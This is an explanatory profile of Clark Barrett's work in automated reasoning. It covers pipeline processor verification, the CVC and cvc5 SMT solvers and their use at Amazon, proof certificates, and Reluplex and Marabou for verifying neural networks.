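# Clark Barrett: automated reasoning, neural network verification and the Stanford Center for Automated Reasoning

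## From Stanford to Centaur: Barrett's posts and the problem they began with

Clark Barrett is a computer scientist at Stanford University who works on automated reasoning, the use of programs to find proofs or counterexamples without step-by-step human guidance. Barrett builds such programs and applies them to computer chips, software and to neural networks, the trained numerical functions behind most current AI. Barrett runs the Stanford Center for Automated Reasoning, known as Centaur, and is one of several directors of the university's Center for AI Safety. According to Stanford's official profile, *Clark Barrett*, Barrett has also been an Amazon Scholar, an academic who works with the company, since 2023.

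### Testing, proof and the solver's answer

Work of this kind starts from a specification, a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. For a sorting program, the specification might require that the output contain the same items as the input, in ascending order. A tester runs the program on some chosen inputs and checks the results against the specification. Formal verification proves mathematically that the system meets its specification for every input the specification covers. The difference matters most when there are too many inputs to try. A processor with 32 registers (small, fast storage cells) of 32 bits each has 2^1024 possible register contents, a number with more than 300 digits, and testing can cover only a negligible fraction of them.

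To have a machine find such a proof, an engineer writes the claim as a logical formula. A formula is satisfiable if some choice of values makes it true, and valid if every choice does. For example, "x > 3 and x < 5" is satisfiable, since x = 4 works, while "x + 0 = x" is valid. Whether a formula is satisfiable or valid can depend on the theory, which is the set of rules that define symbols such as + and <. The formula "x > 3 and x < 4" is satisfiable over the real numbers but not over the whole numbers.

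A claim is valid exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable, so verification tools routinely negate a claim and pass the result to a solver, a program that checks whether a formula is satisfiable. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", nothing can make the claim false, which proves it. If it returns "satisfiable", the values it found are a counterexample, a concrete input on which the system breaks its specification. A solver may also stop without an answer. No program can decide validity for every formula of first-order logic, the standard language of "for all" and "there exists". Barrett's doctoral dissertation, *Checking Validity of Quantifier-Free Formulas in Combinations of First-Order Theories* (2003), therefore gives up some expressive power by leaving out "for all" and "there exists" and admitting only theories for which a decision procedure exists.

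### The Burch-Dill method

The tool behind that dissertation grew out of a problem in chip design. A pipelined processor starts the next instruction before it has finished the last few. The programmer's manual describes a simpler machine, which completes each instruction before starting the next. This simpler machine is the specification that the pipeline implements. The two are hard to compare because at any given moment the pipeline contains half-finished instructions, which correspond to nothing in the manual.

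Jerry Burch and David Dill, who was later Barrett's doctoral adviser, found a way to line them up. Burch and Dill, in *Automatic Verification of Pipelined Microprocessor Control*, start from the fact that almost every processor has a stall setting, under which the instructions already inside run on and no new ones enter. Stall for enough cycles and the pipeline empties. Then discard every part of the state that a programmer cannot see, and what remains is a state of the manual's machine. Write Abs for this whole operation, Fi for one step of the implementation and Fs for one step of the specification. The design is correct if, for every implementation state q,

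Fs(Abs(q)) = Abs(Fi(q)).

On the left, the pipeline empties, then the manual's machine executes the next instruction. On the right, the real design takes in that instruction, then empties its pipeline. Both must end in the same state. Since q is arbitrary, a proof about one step covers runs of any length, because states that match before one step also match after it, when the next step begins.

A machine much smaller than any real processor can show what the formula contains. Suppose a value v is on its way to register d, and the next instruction reads register a, applies some operation f and stores the result in register e. On the left-hand route, v reaches d before the instruction reads anything, so the instruction gets v if a and d are the same register, and the old contents of a if they are not. On the right-hand route, the design reads a while v is still in transit, so designers add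 forwarding, which is extra wiring that sends v directly to the instruction whenever a = d.

A solver can check the design by a case split, which divides the problem into cases and settles each one. If a = d, both routes compute f(v). If a ≠ d, both compute f of the old contents of a. These are the only cases, so the formula is valid. Without forwarding, the case a = d fails, and the solver can produce a counterexample. In one, register 1 holds 5, the value 7 has not yet been written to it, and the instruction adds 10 to register 1. According to the manual the result should be 17, but the design computes 15.

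That argument did not depend on what f computes, so Burch and Dill represented the arithmetic circuits by uninterpreted functions, symbols whose only assumed property is that equal inputs give equal outputs. The checker's running time then does not depend on the width of the data, the number of registers or the number of arithmetic operations. However, the proof assumes that the arithmetic circuits are correct, so somebody has to check them separately.

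Their main test was a five-stage pipeline that implemented six types of instruction from DLX, a processor John Hennessy and David Patterson had designed for teaching. The checker took 15.5 seconds for the program counter (which tracks the next instruction), 34 for the data memory and 9.5 for the registers, and the whole run took under 66 seconds. When Burch and Dill planted a bug in the forwarding logic, the checker produced three counterexamples in about 8 seconds. Earlier processor proofs, most of them for designs without pipelines, had taken months of skilled labour with theorem provers that needed human guidance.

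A real pipeline sometimes loses a cycle, for instance after a branch, and the specification must not advance in that cycle either. To apply the equation, the user therefore supplies a condition that identifies these cycles. A design that got stuck and never executed another instruction could then pass, so Burch and Dill added a separate automatic check that the processor always makes progress.

When instructions and data shared a single memory, the verifier found that the pipeline did not match the manual for some programs that rewrite their own instructions. Burch and Dill considered this complaint inappropriate and split the memory in two, and the proof then succeeded. Their choice is defensible, but the finished proof does not cover self-modifying code, which shows how much a proof depends on its specification. They also acknowledged that DLX was far simpler than a commercial chip and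 that they had not yet dealt with memory systems or interrupts, both of which cause many bugs.

Burch and Dill expected the speed of the logical checker to become a major bottleneck, and in the following years the limited range of formulas it could handle became one too. The original checker handled only equality and uninterpreted functions. Verifying harder designs required arithmetic, arrays and bit-vectors (fixed-length strings of bits, which chips use to store numbers), and the Stanford group added these one after another. *Validity Checking for Combinations of Theories with Equality* (Barrett, Dill and Levitt, 1996) is an early publication from this work. The group released the resulting tool, the Stanford Validity Checker (SVC), to the public in 1998, and outsiders used it on problems unrelated to processors, including the controller of a car's airbag.

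By Barrett's own account, the 1998 release had serious weaknesses. It combined its theories in a "somewhat ad hoc way" and included some that broke the rules of the combination method, which made its developers less sure that its answers were right. Changes to the code often broke it in unpredictable ways. In his dissertation, Barrett rebuilt the system on a framework that he proved correct in a long appendix. The successor, CVC, was the first in a line of solvers that continues today with cvc5.

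### Posts since the doctorate

The dissertation's title page is dated September 2002, and Stanford dates the degree to 2003. According to his Stanford profile, the dissertation introduced the technique now called satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which extends the problem of satisfying and/or/not formulas to formulas about numbers, arrays and other data. That credit is generous if it implies that Barrett invented SMT alone, since he describes the work in the dissertation as repairing and uniting two older methods for combining theories, one by Nelson and Oppen and one by Shostak. He added techniques from the fast solvers for and/or/not formulas that other groups were then building.

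Barrett also worked in industry at 0-In Design Automation, now part of Siemens, helping to build one of the first commercially successful tool sets for assertion-based verification of hardware. An assertion is a short statement that a designer writes into the description of the chip and that must always hold, such as "this queue never overflows". It is a small specification, and writing one takes an engineer much less work than writing the complete second model of the processor that the Burch-Dill method requires.

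Barrett then took an academic post at New York University's Courant Institute of Mathematical Sciences and rose to associate professor there. In 2007, the US National Science Foundation gave Barrett a CAREER award, its grant for junior faculty. *A Versatile and Industrial-Strength SMT Solver* (Barbosa, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) dates two further generations of the solver, CVC3 and CVC4, to 2007 and 2012. Barrett was a visiting scientist at Google from 2015 to 2017 and moved back to Stanford during that period.

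That move took effect on 1 September 2016. According to Stanford News' *Report of the President*, Barrett was appointed Associate Professor (Research) for five years, on the condition that sponsored projects continued to fund the salary and research costs. Barrett is now the Corbel Professor (Research) of Computer Science, and has co-directed the Center for AI Safety since 2019, directed Centaur since 2021 and held the Amazon post since 2023. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society in the field, made Barrett a Distinguished Scientist in 2014 and later a Fellow. Barrett has also won the Computer Aided Verification conference's award twice, in 2021 for work on SMT and in 2024 for work on neural networks.

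### Centaur

Centaur's stated mission is to accelerate research in automated reasoning through new theory and algorithms, "world-class tools" and solutions to real-world problems. (Centaur Technology, a Texas chip company, is unrelated.) Centaur's *People* page lists four faculty members: Barrett, the director; Subhasish Mitra and Caroline Trippel, who both hold posts in computer science and electrical engineering; and the philosopher Thomas Icard. The group also has three research scientists (Aina Niemetz, Mathias Preiner and Nestan Tsiskaridze), two postdoctoral researchers and a dozen doctoral students.

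The center maintains a lot of software for its size. Centaur's *Tools* page lists two SMT solvers, the general-purpose cvc5 and Bitwuzla, which concentrates on bit-vectors, arrays and the floating-point numbers that computers use for fractions. Marabou checks properties of neural networks. Pantograph connects machine-learning programs to Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer checks. Other tools help developers find and diagnose bugs in solvers. Murxla tests a solver with random but legal sequences of calls, and ddSMT reduces an input that triggers odd behaviour to a smaller one that still triggers it.

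Companies pay for part of this. Centaur's *Platinum Members* page sets the yearly fee at $200,000 for platinum members, who it hopes will commit for three years, and $100,000 for gold members. Amazon, AdaCore, Certora and VMware were the founding sponsors in 2022. Members can suggest research problems, and Centaur gives priority to their requests for features and bug fixes, with platinum members ahead of gold. Centaur shares its findings with the public rather than reserving them for members, and it intends to release all its software under open-source licences that suit business use. A member may pay extra to support a particular topic or professor, though the director decides how the program spends that money. Government bodies and other sponsors also provide gifts and grants, according to Centaur's *Additional affiliates and sponsors* page.

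Barrett's role is most visible at the annual meeting, where students and staff present their work to the member companies. On 17 August 2023, according to the programme from Centaur (2023), Barrett opened the day, gave a talk entitled "When AR met AI" (AR is automated reasoning) and closed it. The programme from Centaur (2026) lists Barrett in the same three slots, with a talk on AI-assisted formal verification. The rest of the programme has also moved towards AI. In 2023, two of the ten full talks had AI or language models in their titles. In 2026, four of eleven mentioned AI or neural methods, including talks on a neural tool for finding proofs in Lean and an AI-assisted procedure for verifying hardware.

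The Stanford Center for AI Safety is separate from Centaur and has its own industry program. Stanford University describes the safety center's mission as developing rigorous techniques for building safe and trustworthy AI systems and establishing confidence in their behaviour. Centaur works only on automated reasoning, which is one possible source of such techniques. Barrett is one of the safety center's several directors, and he writes on the Future of Life Institute's *Clark Barrett* page that its concerns include existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity or its prospects. The San Francisco nonprofit also called the Center for AI Safety is a different organisation.

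### Hardware after Burch and Dill

Barrett has also continued to work on chips, alongside solvers and neural networks, much of it with Mitra. Their best-known method is Symbolic QED (quick error detection). It began as an aid to post-silicon validation, the search for design errors in manufactured chips, and a paper on it won the best-paper prize at the IEEE International Test Conference in 2015. Barrett, Mitra, David Lin and Eshan Singh received a US patent on the method in January 2020. Later papers applied it to designs not yet manufactured, including car microcontrollers in a 2019 industrial case study, and then to hardware accelerators, which are chips that speed up one kind of computation.

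Centaur's other main hardware tool, Pono, is a model checker, a program that determines whether a system can ever get from a permitted initial state to one that violates the specification. The Burch-Dill equation concerns a single step from an arbitrary state, while a model checker reasons about whole sequences of steps. An earlier version of Pono, CoSA2, took first place in the 2019 Hardware Model Checking Competition. The 2026 meeting included a talk on Pono 2.0, which covers both safety (nothing bad ever happens) and liveness (something good eventually does). Burch and Dill needed a liveness property to rule out a processor that permanently stops executing instructions. Pono passes its formulas to an SMT solver through a common interface, Smt-Switch, so what it can check depends on the solver's speed.

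## Deciding whether a formula can be true: the CVC solvers and their use at Amazon

SVC, the first solver in Barrett's line, settled a formula by repeated case splits. It took an atomic statement from the formula (one such as x ≤ 1, which contains no "and", "or" or "not"), assumed it was true and simplified the rest. If that failed, it assumed the statement was false and tried again. This worked well on some formulas, but a small change to a formula could greatly increase the running time.

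Meanwhile, other groups had built very fast programs for SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula built from "and", "or" and "not" can be made true by some choice of true/false values for its variables. One of the best was Chaff, from Princeton University. But a SAT solver cannot do arithmetic. It treats "x ≥ 3" and "x ≤ 1" as two unrelated symbols, so it may set both to true.

### A SAT solver and a theory checker in a loop

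Barrett, Dill and Stump (2002), in *Checking Satisfiability of First-Order Formulas by Incremental Translation to SAT*, found a way to use Chaff on richer formulas. They assumed that they already had a theory checker, a program that decides whether a plain list of atomic statements and negated atomic statements (together called literals) is consistent. Their procedure then has four steps:

1. Replace each distinct atomic statement with a true/false variable.
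2. Ask the SAT solver for values that make the resulting formula true. If there are none, the original formula is unsatisfiable.
3. Turn the values back into literals and give them to the theory checker. If they are consistent, the original formula is satisfiable.
4. If they conflict, add a clause (literals joined by "or") that rules out the conflict, and return to step 2.

Take the formula

x ≥ 3 ∧ (x ≤ 1 ∨ y = x) ∧ y ≤ 2,

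where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". Write A for x ≥ 3, B for x ≤ 1, C for y = x and D for y ≤ 2, which gives A ∧ (B ∨ C) ∧ D. Suppose the SAT solver proposes that A, B and D are true and C is false. No number is both at least 3 and at most 1, so the procedure adds the clause ¬A ∨ ¬B ("not A or not B"). Since A has to be true, B is now false, and C must be true instead. But then y equals x, so y is at least 3 and also at most 2. The procedure adds ¬A ∨ ¬C ∨ ¬D. Now A and D force both B and C to be false, while B ∨ C requires one of them, and the SAT solver reports that no values work. The formula is unsatisfiable. Both added clauses are truths of arithmetic, so they cannot have excluded a genuine solution.

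Most of the difficulty is in step 4. The obvious clause to add is the negation of the whole assignment, but in the example this would take three rounds instead of two, because a clause ruling out "A, B, D and not C" still permits "A, B, C and D". If only two of an assignment's n + 2 literals conflict, the loop may have to reject the same conflict once for every setting of the other n, up to 2^n times. With 30 irrelevant literals, that is more than a billion rounds.

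A clause should therefore name only the literals that cause the contradiction. Removing literals one at a time and rechecking the rest finds them, but a few experiments showed that this was far too slow. CVC, the successor to SVC, could already produce a proof of any fact it derived. After a discussion with Cormac Flanagan of Compaq, Barrett and colleagues added a mode that skips the full proof and records only which assumptions each fact depends on. When the checker derives a contradiction, this record shows which literals caused it. The set is not always the smallest possible, but it was usually close, and the tracking typically added about 20% overhead.

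The loop above is lazy because the theory checker waits for a complete assignment. In the eager version, the SAT solver sends the theory checker each choice as it makes it, so the checker finds a conflict between two early choices before the solver has set hundreds of other variables. This requires a theory checker that can quickly add and withdraw literals and a SAT solver that accepts new clauses during the search, so the group modified Chaff. On one processor benchmark, v-dlx-pc, the version with whole-assignment clauses had not finished after 10,000 seconds. Lazy checking with short clauses needed 6,158 rounds and 792 seconds, while eager checking took 3.22 seconds.

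One common SAT shortcut also had to be dropped. If a variable never appears negated, a SAT solver can normally fix it as true, since this can't turn a true formula false. This can fail when the variables stand for statements about numbers. In x ≥ 3 ∧ (x ≤ 1 ∨ y = x), the statement x ≤ 1 never appears negated, but fixing it as true would contradict x ≥ 3 and lose the solution x = y = 3.

The group tested the finished system on 12 processor-verification problems, using an 800 MHz Pentium III. These are six of the results, in seconds:

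| Benchmark | SVC | CVC without Chaff | CVC with Chaff |
|---|---|---|---|
| bool-dlx1-c | 776 | over 10,000 | 1.14 |
| bool-dlx2-cc-bug01 | over 10,000 | over 10,000 | 833 |
| v-dlx-pc | 503 | 5,082 | 6.10 |
| v-dlx-dmem | 31.7 | 2,820 | 3.48 |
| pp-bloaddata | 5.35 | 338 | 4.51 |
| dlx-pc | 0.15 | 0.68 | 1.04 |

Chaff made CVC faster on every problem except dlx-pc, the easiest. SVC was still faster on four of the 12 problems, all old ones that its developers had used to tune it. The final version of CVC also replaced Chaff's rule for choosing the next case with one that follows the structure of the original formula. This helped on eight problems and hurt on four, sometimes badly. The new rule increased the time for bool-dlx2-cc-bug01 from 11.4 seconds to 833.

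Solver builders still use this design. *Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents a new solver in which a SAT solver proposes values and separate theory modules return clauses.

### Passing equalities between theories

The theory checker in step 3 often receives literals from several theories at once, such as x ≤ y, y ≤ x and f(x) ≠ f(y), where f is an uninterpreted function. These literals are contradictory, but a procedure for arithmetic cannot detect this alone because it has no rules for f, and neither can a procedure for functions, which has no rules for ≤. The arithmetic procedure therefore derives x = y from the first two literals and passes it to the function procedure, which derives f(x) = f(y), contradicting the third. Nelson and Oppen published this method in 1979. According to CVC4's *History of CVC*, it is the source of the word "Cooperating" in CVC's full name, the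 Cooperating Validity Checker.

The method requires that the theories share no symbols except equality and that each be stably infinite, meaning that any satisfiable formula without "for all" or "there exists" can also be satisfied in an infinite domain. Without the second condition, one theory might allow only two objects while the other requires three. Passing single equalities is enough only if the theories are also convex, meaning that whenever some facts imply that at least one of several equalities holds, they imply a particular one. Whole-number arithmetic is not convex. If x is a whole number from 1 to 2, a = 1 and b = 2, then x equals a or b, but neither equality follows on its own, so the solver has to split into cases.

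Shostak's method, from 1984, applies to fewer theories but also provides a recipe for building each theory's procedure. It needs one routine that rewrites expressions into a standard form, so that equal expressions become identical, and another that solves an equation for a variable. Barrett showed in the dissertation that, for linear arithmetic, a simple core of the method is ordinary elimination. From x + 3y − 2z = 1 and x − y − 6z = 1 it obtains x = 1 + 5z and y = −z. If the list also contains y + x ≠ x − z, substitution turns both sides into 1 + 4z, so the list is contradictory.

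Some studies had found Shostak's method up to ten times faster than Nelson and Oppen's, but his original paper contained errors and was hard to follow. The dissertation proved that Shostak's method is a special case of Nelson and Oppen's. The proof relied on a new theorem, that a convex theory is stably infinite if it has no models with only one element. A solver could therefore use Shostak's fast substitutions for the theories that allow them and the general method for the rest.

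The correctness proof in the appendix shows that any answer the framework gives is right, but not that it always reaches an answer. Barrett left out a proof of termination because the rest had been so hard, and because failures to terminate are easier to notice in practice. The proof also covers only the algorithm, not the running program, most of which Aaron Stump wrote. Barrett later wondered whether a verified algorithm justified "the enormous effort required", but concluded that nothing else forces the same depth of understanding.

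SMT should also not be credited to the dissertation alone because other researchers were doing similar work. Flanagan, Rajeev Joshi and James Saxe at Compaq had independently developed a very similar way of combining SAT with theories, and Leonardo de Moura, Harald Ruess and Maria Sorea at the research institute SRI had a similar one. The 2002 paper acknowledges both and describes their implementations as lazy and of unknown speed, while CVC was eager and had reported timings. Barrett was one of several people who arrived at SMT at about the same time, and CVC gave early evidence that it could be fast. He also shared the 2021 Computer Aided Verification award with other researchers.

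### From SVC to cvc5

Barrett (2011) listed the "headaches" of each solver in *From SVC to CVC4*, and all four finished solvers had software that was "too entangled". SVC also had primitive reasoning about "and", "or" and "not", and rigid rules for adding theories. CVC (2002) added Chaff, proofs and the new combination framework. CVC Lite (2003) added quantifiers ("for all" and "there exists") and formulas that mix whole and real numbers. Calypto, a company, used CVC Lite to check that pairs of hardware designs were equivalent, but the solver was slow.

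Barrett developed CVC3 (2007) at New York University with Cesare Tinelli, a computer scientist at the University of Iowa. It had a newer SAT solver, MiniSat, at its core and better procedures for bit-vectors and data types. It was still slow, and it was incomplete for theories that are not stably infinite. Its developers blamed the slowness on high memory use and heavy computation deep in the design, so they wrote CVC4 from scratch. In the 2011 talk, the only difficulty Barrett mentioned with CVC4 was keeping it from becoming entangled as well. Barrett added that the field moves so fast that developers may have to start again every few years anyway.

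cvc5 (2022) builds on CVC4's code, and its new name reflects a mostly new team and a decade of additions. In *cvc5*, Barbosa, Barrett and colleagues compared the solver with CVC4 and with Z3, a widely used solver from Microsoft, on 379,750 standard problems with a limit of 20 minutes each. cvc5 solved 346,638 of them, CVC4 342,559 and Z3 340,819, and no two solvers gave contradictory answers. cvc5's overall lead was small, but the results varied widely by subject. Z3 solved more problems in non-linear whole-number arithmetic (18,357 against 17,525), and cvc5 solved many more quantified formulas about equality (6,677 against 4,688).

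### Access policies at Amazon

On 16 July 2018 Byron Cook, a scientist at Amazon, gave a keynote at the Federated Logic Conference in Oxford about the use of CVC at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. Barrett was in the audience and was "kind of stunned", according to Amazon Science's *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers*. Amazon then gave Barrett's laboratory small research grants, then larger ones, and the collaboration led to his Amazon Scholar post. One of his main partners there is Robert Jones, who was also a student of Dill's and worked on SVC.

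AWS customers write policies that state who may read or change their data. Each policy contains statements that allow requests and statements that deny them. AWS grants a request if at least one "allow" statement matches it and no "deny" statement does. Suppose a company called Acme allows its own staff to read everything, allows anyone to read files whose path begins with "public/", and denies all requests from its guest network. The condition for access is

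(org = acme ∨ path begins with "public/") ∧ ¬(network = guest).

To find out whether an outsider can read the payroll files, a tool adds org ≠ acme and "path begins with 'payroll/'" and passes the whole formula to a solver. Since the requester is an outsider, only the "public/" statement could allow the request. The theory of strings rules that out, because no path begins with both "public/" and "payroll/". The formula is therefore unsatisfiable, which proves that no outsider can read those files. If an administrator shortens "public/" to "p", the formula becomes satisfiable, and the solver returns a counterexample such as an outside request for "payroll/january".

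IAM Access Analyzer, an AWS service that shows customers who can reach their resources, relies on cvc5 for this kind of analysis. Amazon also uses cvc5 in Bedrock, its platform for AI models, for a feature called Automated Reasoning checks, which compares text with an organisation's rules. The solver's guarantee covers only the formula, so an error in translating the text into logic can still produce a wrong verdict. More recently, cvc5 has helped to analyse specifications and generate tests in Kiro, a programming tool built around AI agents.

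According to an Amazon Science article, these uses add up to about one billion solver calls a day. The article mentions Kiro, which Amazon launched in 2025, so it dates from that year or later. The figure is Amazon's own and doesn't measure how many mistakes the checks catch.

At this scale, an improvement on average may not be good enough. Barrett says in the article that a change to the code does better 80% of the time and worse 20%, which is "not so great in some contexts". Access control is one such context, because AWS's policy checker, Zelkova, treats data as public if a solver runs out of time. A customer who has told AWS to block public access can then lose access to their own files without having changed anything. Early versions of cvc5 timed out on some formulas that CVC4 had solved, so AWS kept both, ran them alongside versions of Z3 and used whichever answer came first.

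Outside researchers have found the same unevenness. In *Checking Information Flow in Cloud-based IoT Access Control Policies (Extended Version)* (2026), cvc5 was almost always faster than Z3. But *CloudSec* (2023) reports that cvc5 hung on a simple comparison of two path patterns, "/sys1*" and "/*", that Z3 solved.

Barrett also told Amazon Science that academics without access to real problems can easily build "the wrong tool", and admitted having done so. Barrett now prefers to find a problem first, then ask which method would solve it.

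### Certificates for "unsatisfiable"

A wrong "unsatisfiable" is harder to notice than an error that locks customers out of their files, because those customers will complain. If a bug made the solver answer "unsatisfiable" for the payroll formula with the shortened path, the administrator would believe the files were private while anyone could read them.

Anyone can check a "satisfiable" answer by substituting the solver's values into the formula, but Philipp (2026) points out in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* that an "unsatisfiable" answer leaves nothing to inspect. Philipp found soundness defects in five solvers. Four of them, including Z3, could wrongly report "unsatisfiable", and the fifth produced valid proofs about a different problem from the one it was given. Shah and colleagues counted 358,294 lines of code in cvc5, too many for the kind of line-by-line proof in Barrett's dissertation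 to be realistic.

The alternative is to check each answer. A proof certificate is a record of the solver's reasoning that a smaller, separate program can check. For the formula worked through earlier, it could be this short:

1. A, from the formula.
2. B ∨ C, from the formula.
3. D, from the formula.
4. ¬A ∨ ¬B, by arithmetic: 3 ≤ x ≤ 1 would give 3 ≤ 1.
5. ¬A ∨ ¬C ∨ ¬D, by arithmetic: 3 ≤ x = y ≤ 2 would give 3 ≤ 2.
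6. Contradiction: lines 1 and 4 exclude B, line 2 then requires C, and lines 1, 3 and 5 exclude C.

The checker does no searching, and its result doesn't depend on how the solver found lines 4 and 5. A bug in the solver can still produce a bad certificate, but a sound checker will reject it.

CVC4's proof system was incomplete, so the cvc5 team wrote a new one that covers nearly all of the solver's theories and simplification steps. They wanted the extra work of producing a proof to grow no faster than the solving time, and checking a proof to be inherently easier than solving the problem. However, cvc5 solved fewer problems than CVC4 in linear whole-number arithmetic without quantifiers (8,619 against 8,778), which Barbosa and colleagues attribute to code they had reorganised to support proofs.

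Shah and colleagues, most of them at AWS, instead wrote Sundance, a solver of only 13,612 lines that handles fewer theories and gives a certificate with every "unsatisfiable" answer. They tested it on 4,086 formulas from Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs, which they had set aside during development. Sundance solved 86.7% of them within 10 seconds and cvc5 solved 90.5%. Within 60 seconds, the figures were 90.2% and 95.3%. For this use, most of cvc5's extra code adds only a few percentage points to the share of formulas solved, though cvc5 also handles many kinds of formula that Sundance does not accept.

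Certificates require users to trust the checker instead of the solver, and checkers have bugs too. Philipp found defects in three of them, including drat-trim, a checker for SAT proofs. But a checker is small enough to verify, and Philipp's system accepts an "unsatisfiable" result only when a checker with a machine-checked soundness proof has approved the certificate.

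## Checking what a neural network can do: Reluplex and Marabou

A trained neural network is a fixed numerical function, so a solver can analyze it much as it would a circuit or an access policy. The user supplies the network, a range of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs. The solver either finds an input in the range that produces a forbidden output or proves that none exists.

Much of the function is easy to handle because each unit in a network computes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, and solvers have dealt with linear arithmetic for decades. The activation function that the unit then applies to this sum is harder. In many networks it is a ReLU, which keeps a positive number and turns a negative one into zero. A ReLU is "active" in the first case and "inactive" in the second.

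### A network with two ReLUs

Take a network with one input x, between −1 and 1, and one output z:

h1 = ReLU(x), h2 = ReLU(x − 0.5), z = h1 − 2·h2.

The claim is that z never exceeds 0.6.

The check that takes the least computation uses intervals. Since h1 lies between 0 and 1 and h2 between 0 and 0.5, z is at most 1 − 2·0 = 1. This bound doesn't settle the claim, because the calculation combines the largest h1 with the smallest h2, and no single x produces both.

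A linear relaxation keeps track of x. It replaces each ReLU with the smallest triangle that contains its graph, so h1 must be at least 0, at least x and at most (x + 1)/2, with similar limits for h2. The largest z is now 0.75, at x = 0.5, h1 = 0.75 and h2 = 0. This bound is better but still too high, and the network cannot produce these values because ReLU(0.5) is 0.5.

A case split on h1 alone is enough. If h1 is inactive, it equals 0 and z cannot be positive. If h1 is active, it equals x, and the relaxation gives z a maximum of 0.5, again at x = 0.5. In both cases z stays below 0.6, so the claim is true. If the claim had been z ≤ 0.4, x = 0.5 would have been a real counterexample.

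A solver that split on every ReLU would have to check 2^n cases for n ReLUs, or about 2 × 10^90 cases for a network with 300.

### Repair first, split later

*Reluplex* (2017) presented a way to put off most of the splits. Guy Katz and Barrett wrote the paper with David Dill, Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer, all then at Stanford. Earlier methods either could handle only about 20 hidden units or worked only on input regions so small that no ReLU could change state.

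They started from the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving linear equations and inequalities. Simplex begins with values that satisfy all the equations but may break some upper or lower bounds. It then adjusts the variables until every bound holds, or until one variable is out of bounds and no adjustment can bring it back. Reluplex ("ReLU with simplex") gives each ReLU two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows the output to differ from the ReLU of the input.

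To test the claim above, the solver looks for z ≥ 0.6. It might start with everything at 0 except the input to h2, which is −0.5. Because z is too low, the solver raises h1 to 0.6. All the linear constraints now hold, but h1 no longer equals ReLU(x), so the solver repairs the pair by moving x to 0.6. This raises the input to h2 to 0.1, so h2 must also rise to 0.1, and z drops to 0.4. Another round of repairs leaves z at 0.2.

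On many problems, such repairs reach a solution without any split. In this example they never do, so the solver must eventually split. The 2017 program split on a ReLU after repairing it five times. Splitting on h1 gives two cases. If h1 is active, z ≥ 0.6 forces x to be at least 0.6, so the input to h2 is positive and h2 must be active too. Then z = x − 2(x − 0.5) = 1 − x, which requires x to be at most 0.4, a contradiction. If h1 is inactive, z cannot be positive. Both cases fail, so the answer is "unsatisfiable".

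Deriving tighter bounds in this way settled h2 without a second split. On real networks, Katz and colleagues often observed that after splits on about 10% of the ReLUs, the derived bounds fixed all the others.

No known trick removes the exponential worst case, because the problem is NP-complete. Checking a proposed counterexample is easy, since one only has to run the network on it, but finding one can be as hard as SAT. The proof builds a network out of a logical formula. If q1, q2 and q3 are each 0 or 1, then

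1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3)

equals 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise, so a single ReLU computes "or". A network with one such unit per clause can reach its maximum output only if some assignment satisfies every clause. A fast method for all ReLU networks would therefore be a fast method for SAT, which most computer scientists believe impossible.

The published proof reached the right conclusion but had gaps. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) repaired them and showed that the problem stays hard for networks with just one layer. One gap, according to *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), was that the original argument relied on guessing real numbers without limiting how long they could be when written out.

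### The aircraft experiment

Julian and Kochenderfer had been working on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its advice came from a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, a size that was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. An experimental version replaced the table with 45 neural networks that together took up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. Its five inputs describe the distance, angles and speeds of the two aircraft, and its five outputs score the possible advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

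General-purpose solvers could do little with these networks. On eight simple test questions, with four hours for each, CVC4 and Z3 answered none, and the commercial optimiser Gurobi answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. Katz and colleagues then tested ten properties that matter for flight, including these seven:

| Intended behaviour | Networks tested | Outcome | Total time |
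|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: "clear" scores below a fixed limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| Same situation: "clear" is never the worst option | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 hours |
| Intruder close ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | all proved | 8 hours |
| Intruder close ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear" | 42 | all proved | 3.5 hours |
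| Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear" | 1 | proved | 50 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | violated | 11 hours |

They proved the other three as well, each on a single network. The violation in the last row was a real defect. Reluplex found an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table, confirming a discrepancy also seen in simulations. The team planned to retrain the network.

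The experiment showed that a complete method could handle networks about ten times larger than before, on questions engineers cared about. The paper appeared at the Computer Aided Verification conference. Barrett shared that conference's 2024 award with Katz, Dill, Julian, Kochenderfer and others.

### Marabou and the competition

Marabou (2019) began as a complete rewrite of Reluplex with its own simplex engine. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes what the group, led by Katz and Barrett, has since replaced. The first version accepted only ReLU and maximum functions, while the second accepts more than ten kinds of non-linear function.

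DeepSoI has replaced Reluplex as the default procedure. It adds up how far the current values are from satisfying each ReLU and tries to reduce that total to zero. At the spurious point in the worked example, h1 is 0.75 instead of 0.5 and h2 is correct, so the total is 0.25. If the total does not reach zero, the solver splits on the ReLU that affects it most. Marabou 2.0 also passes bounds through the network layer by layer, as in the first two steps of the example, at every stage of the search. It can divide a problem among several processors.

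These changes made new applications possible. Researchers used Marabou to check whether Decima, a neural scheduler for computing clusters, satisfied a form of fairness in which users cannot get their jobs run earlier by misstating what the jobs need. The property held for the vast majority of the job profiles they examined but failed for some. Another group used Marabou to look for infinite loops in a robot's navigation network.

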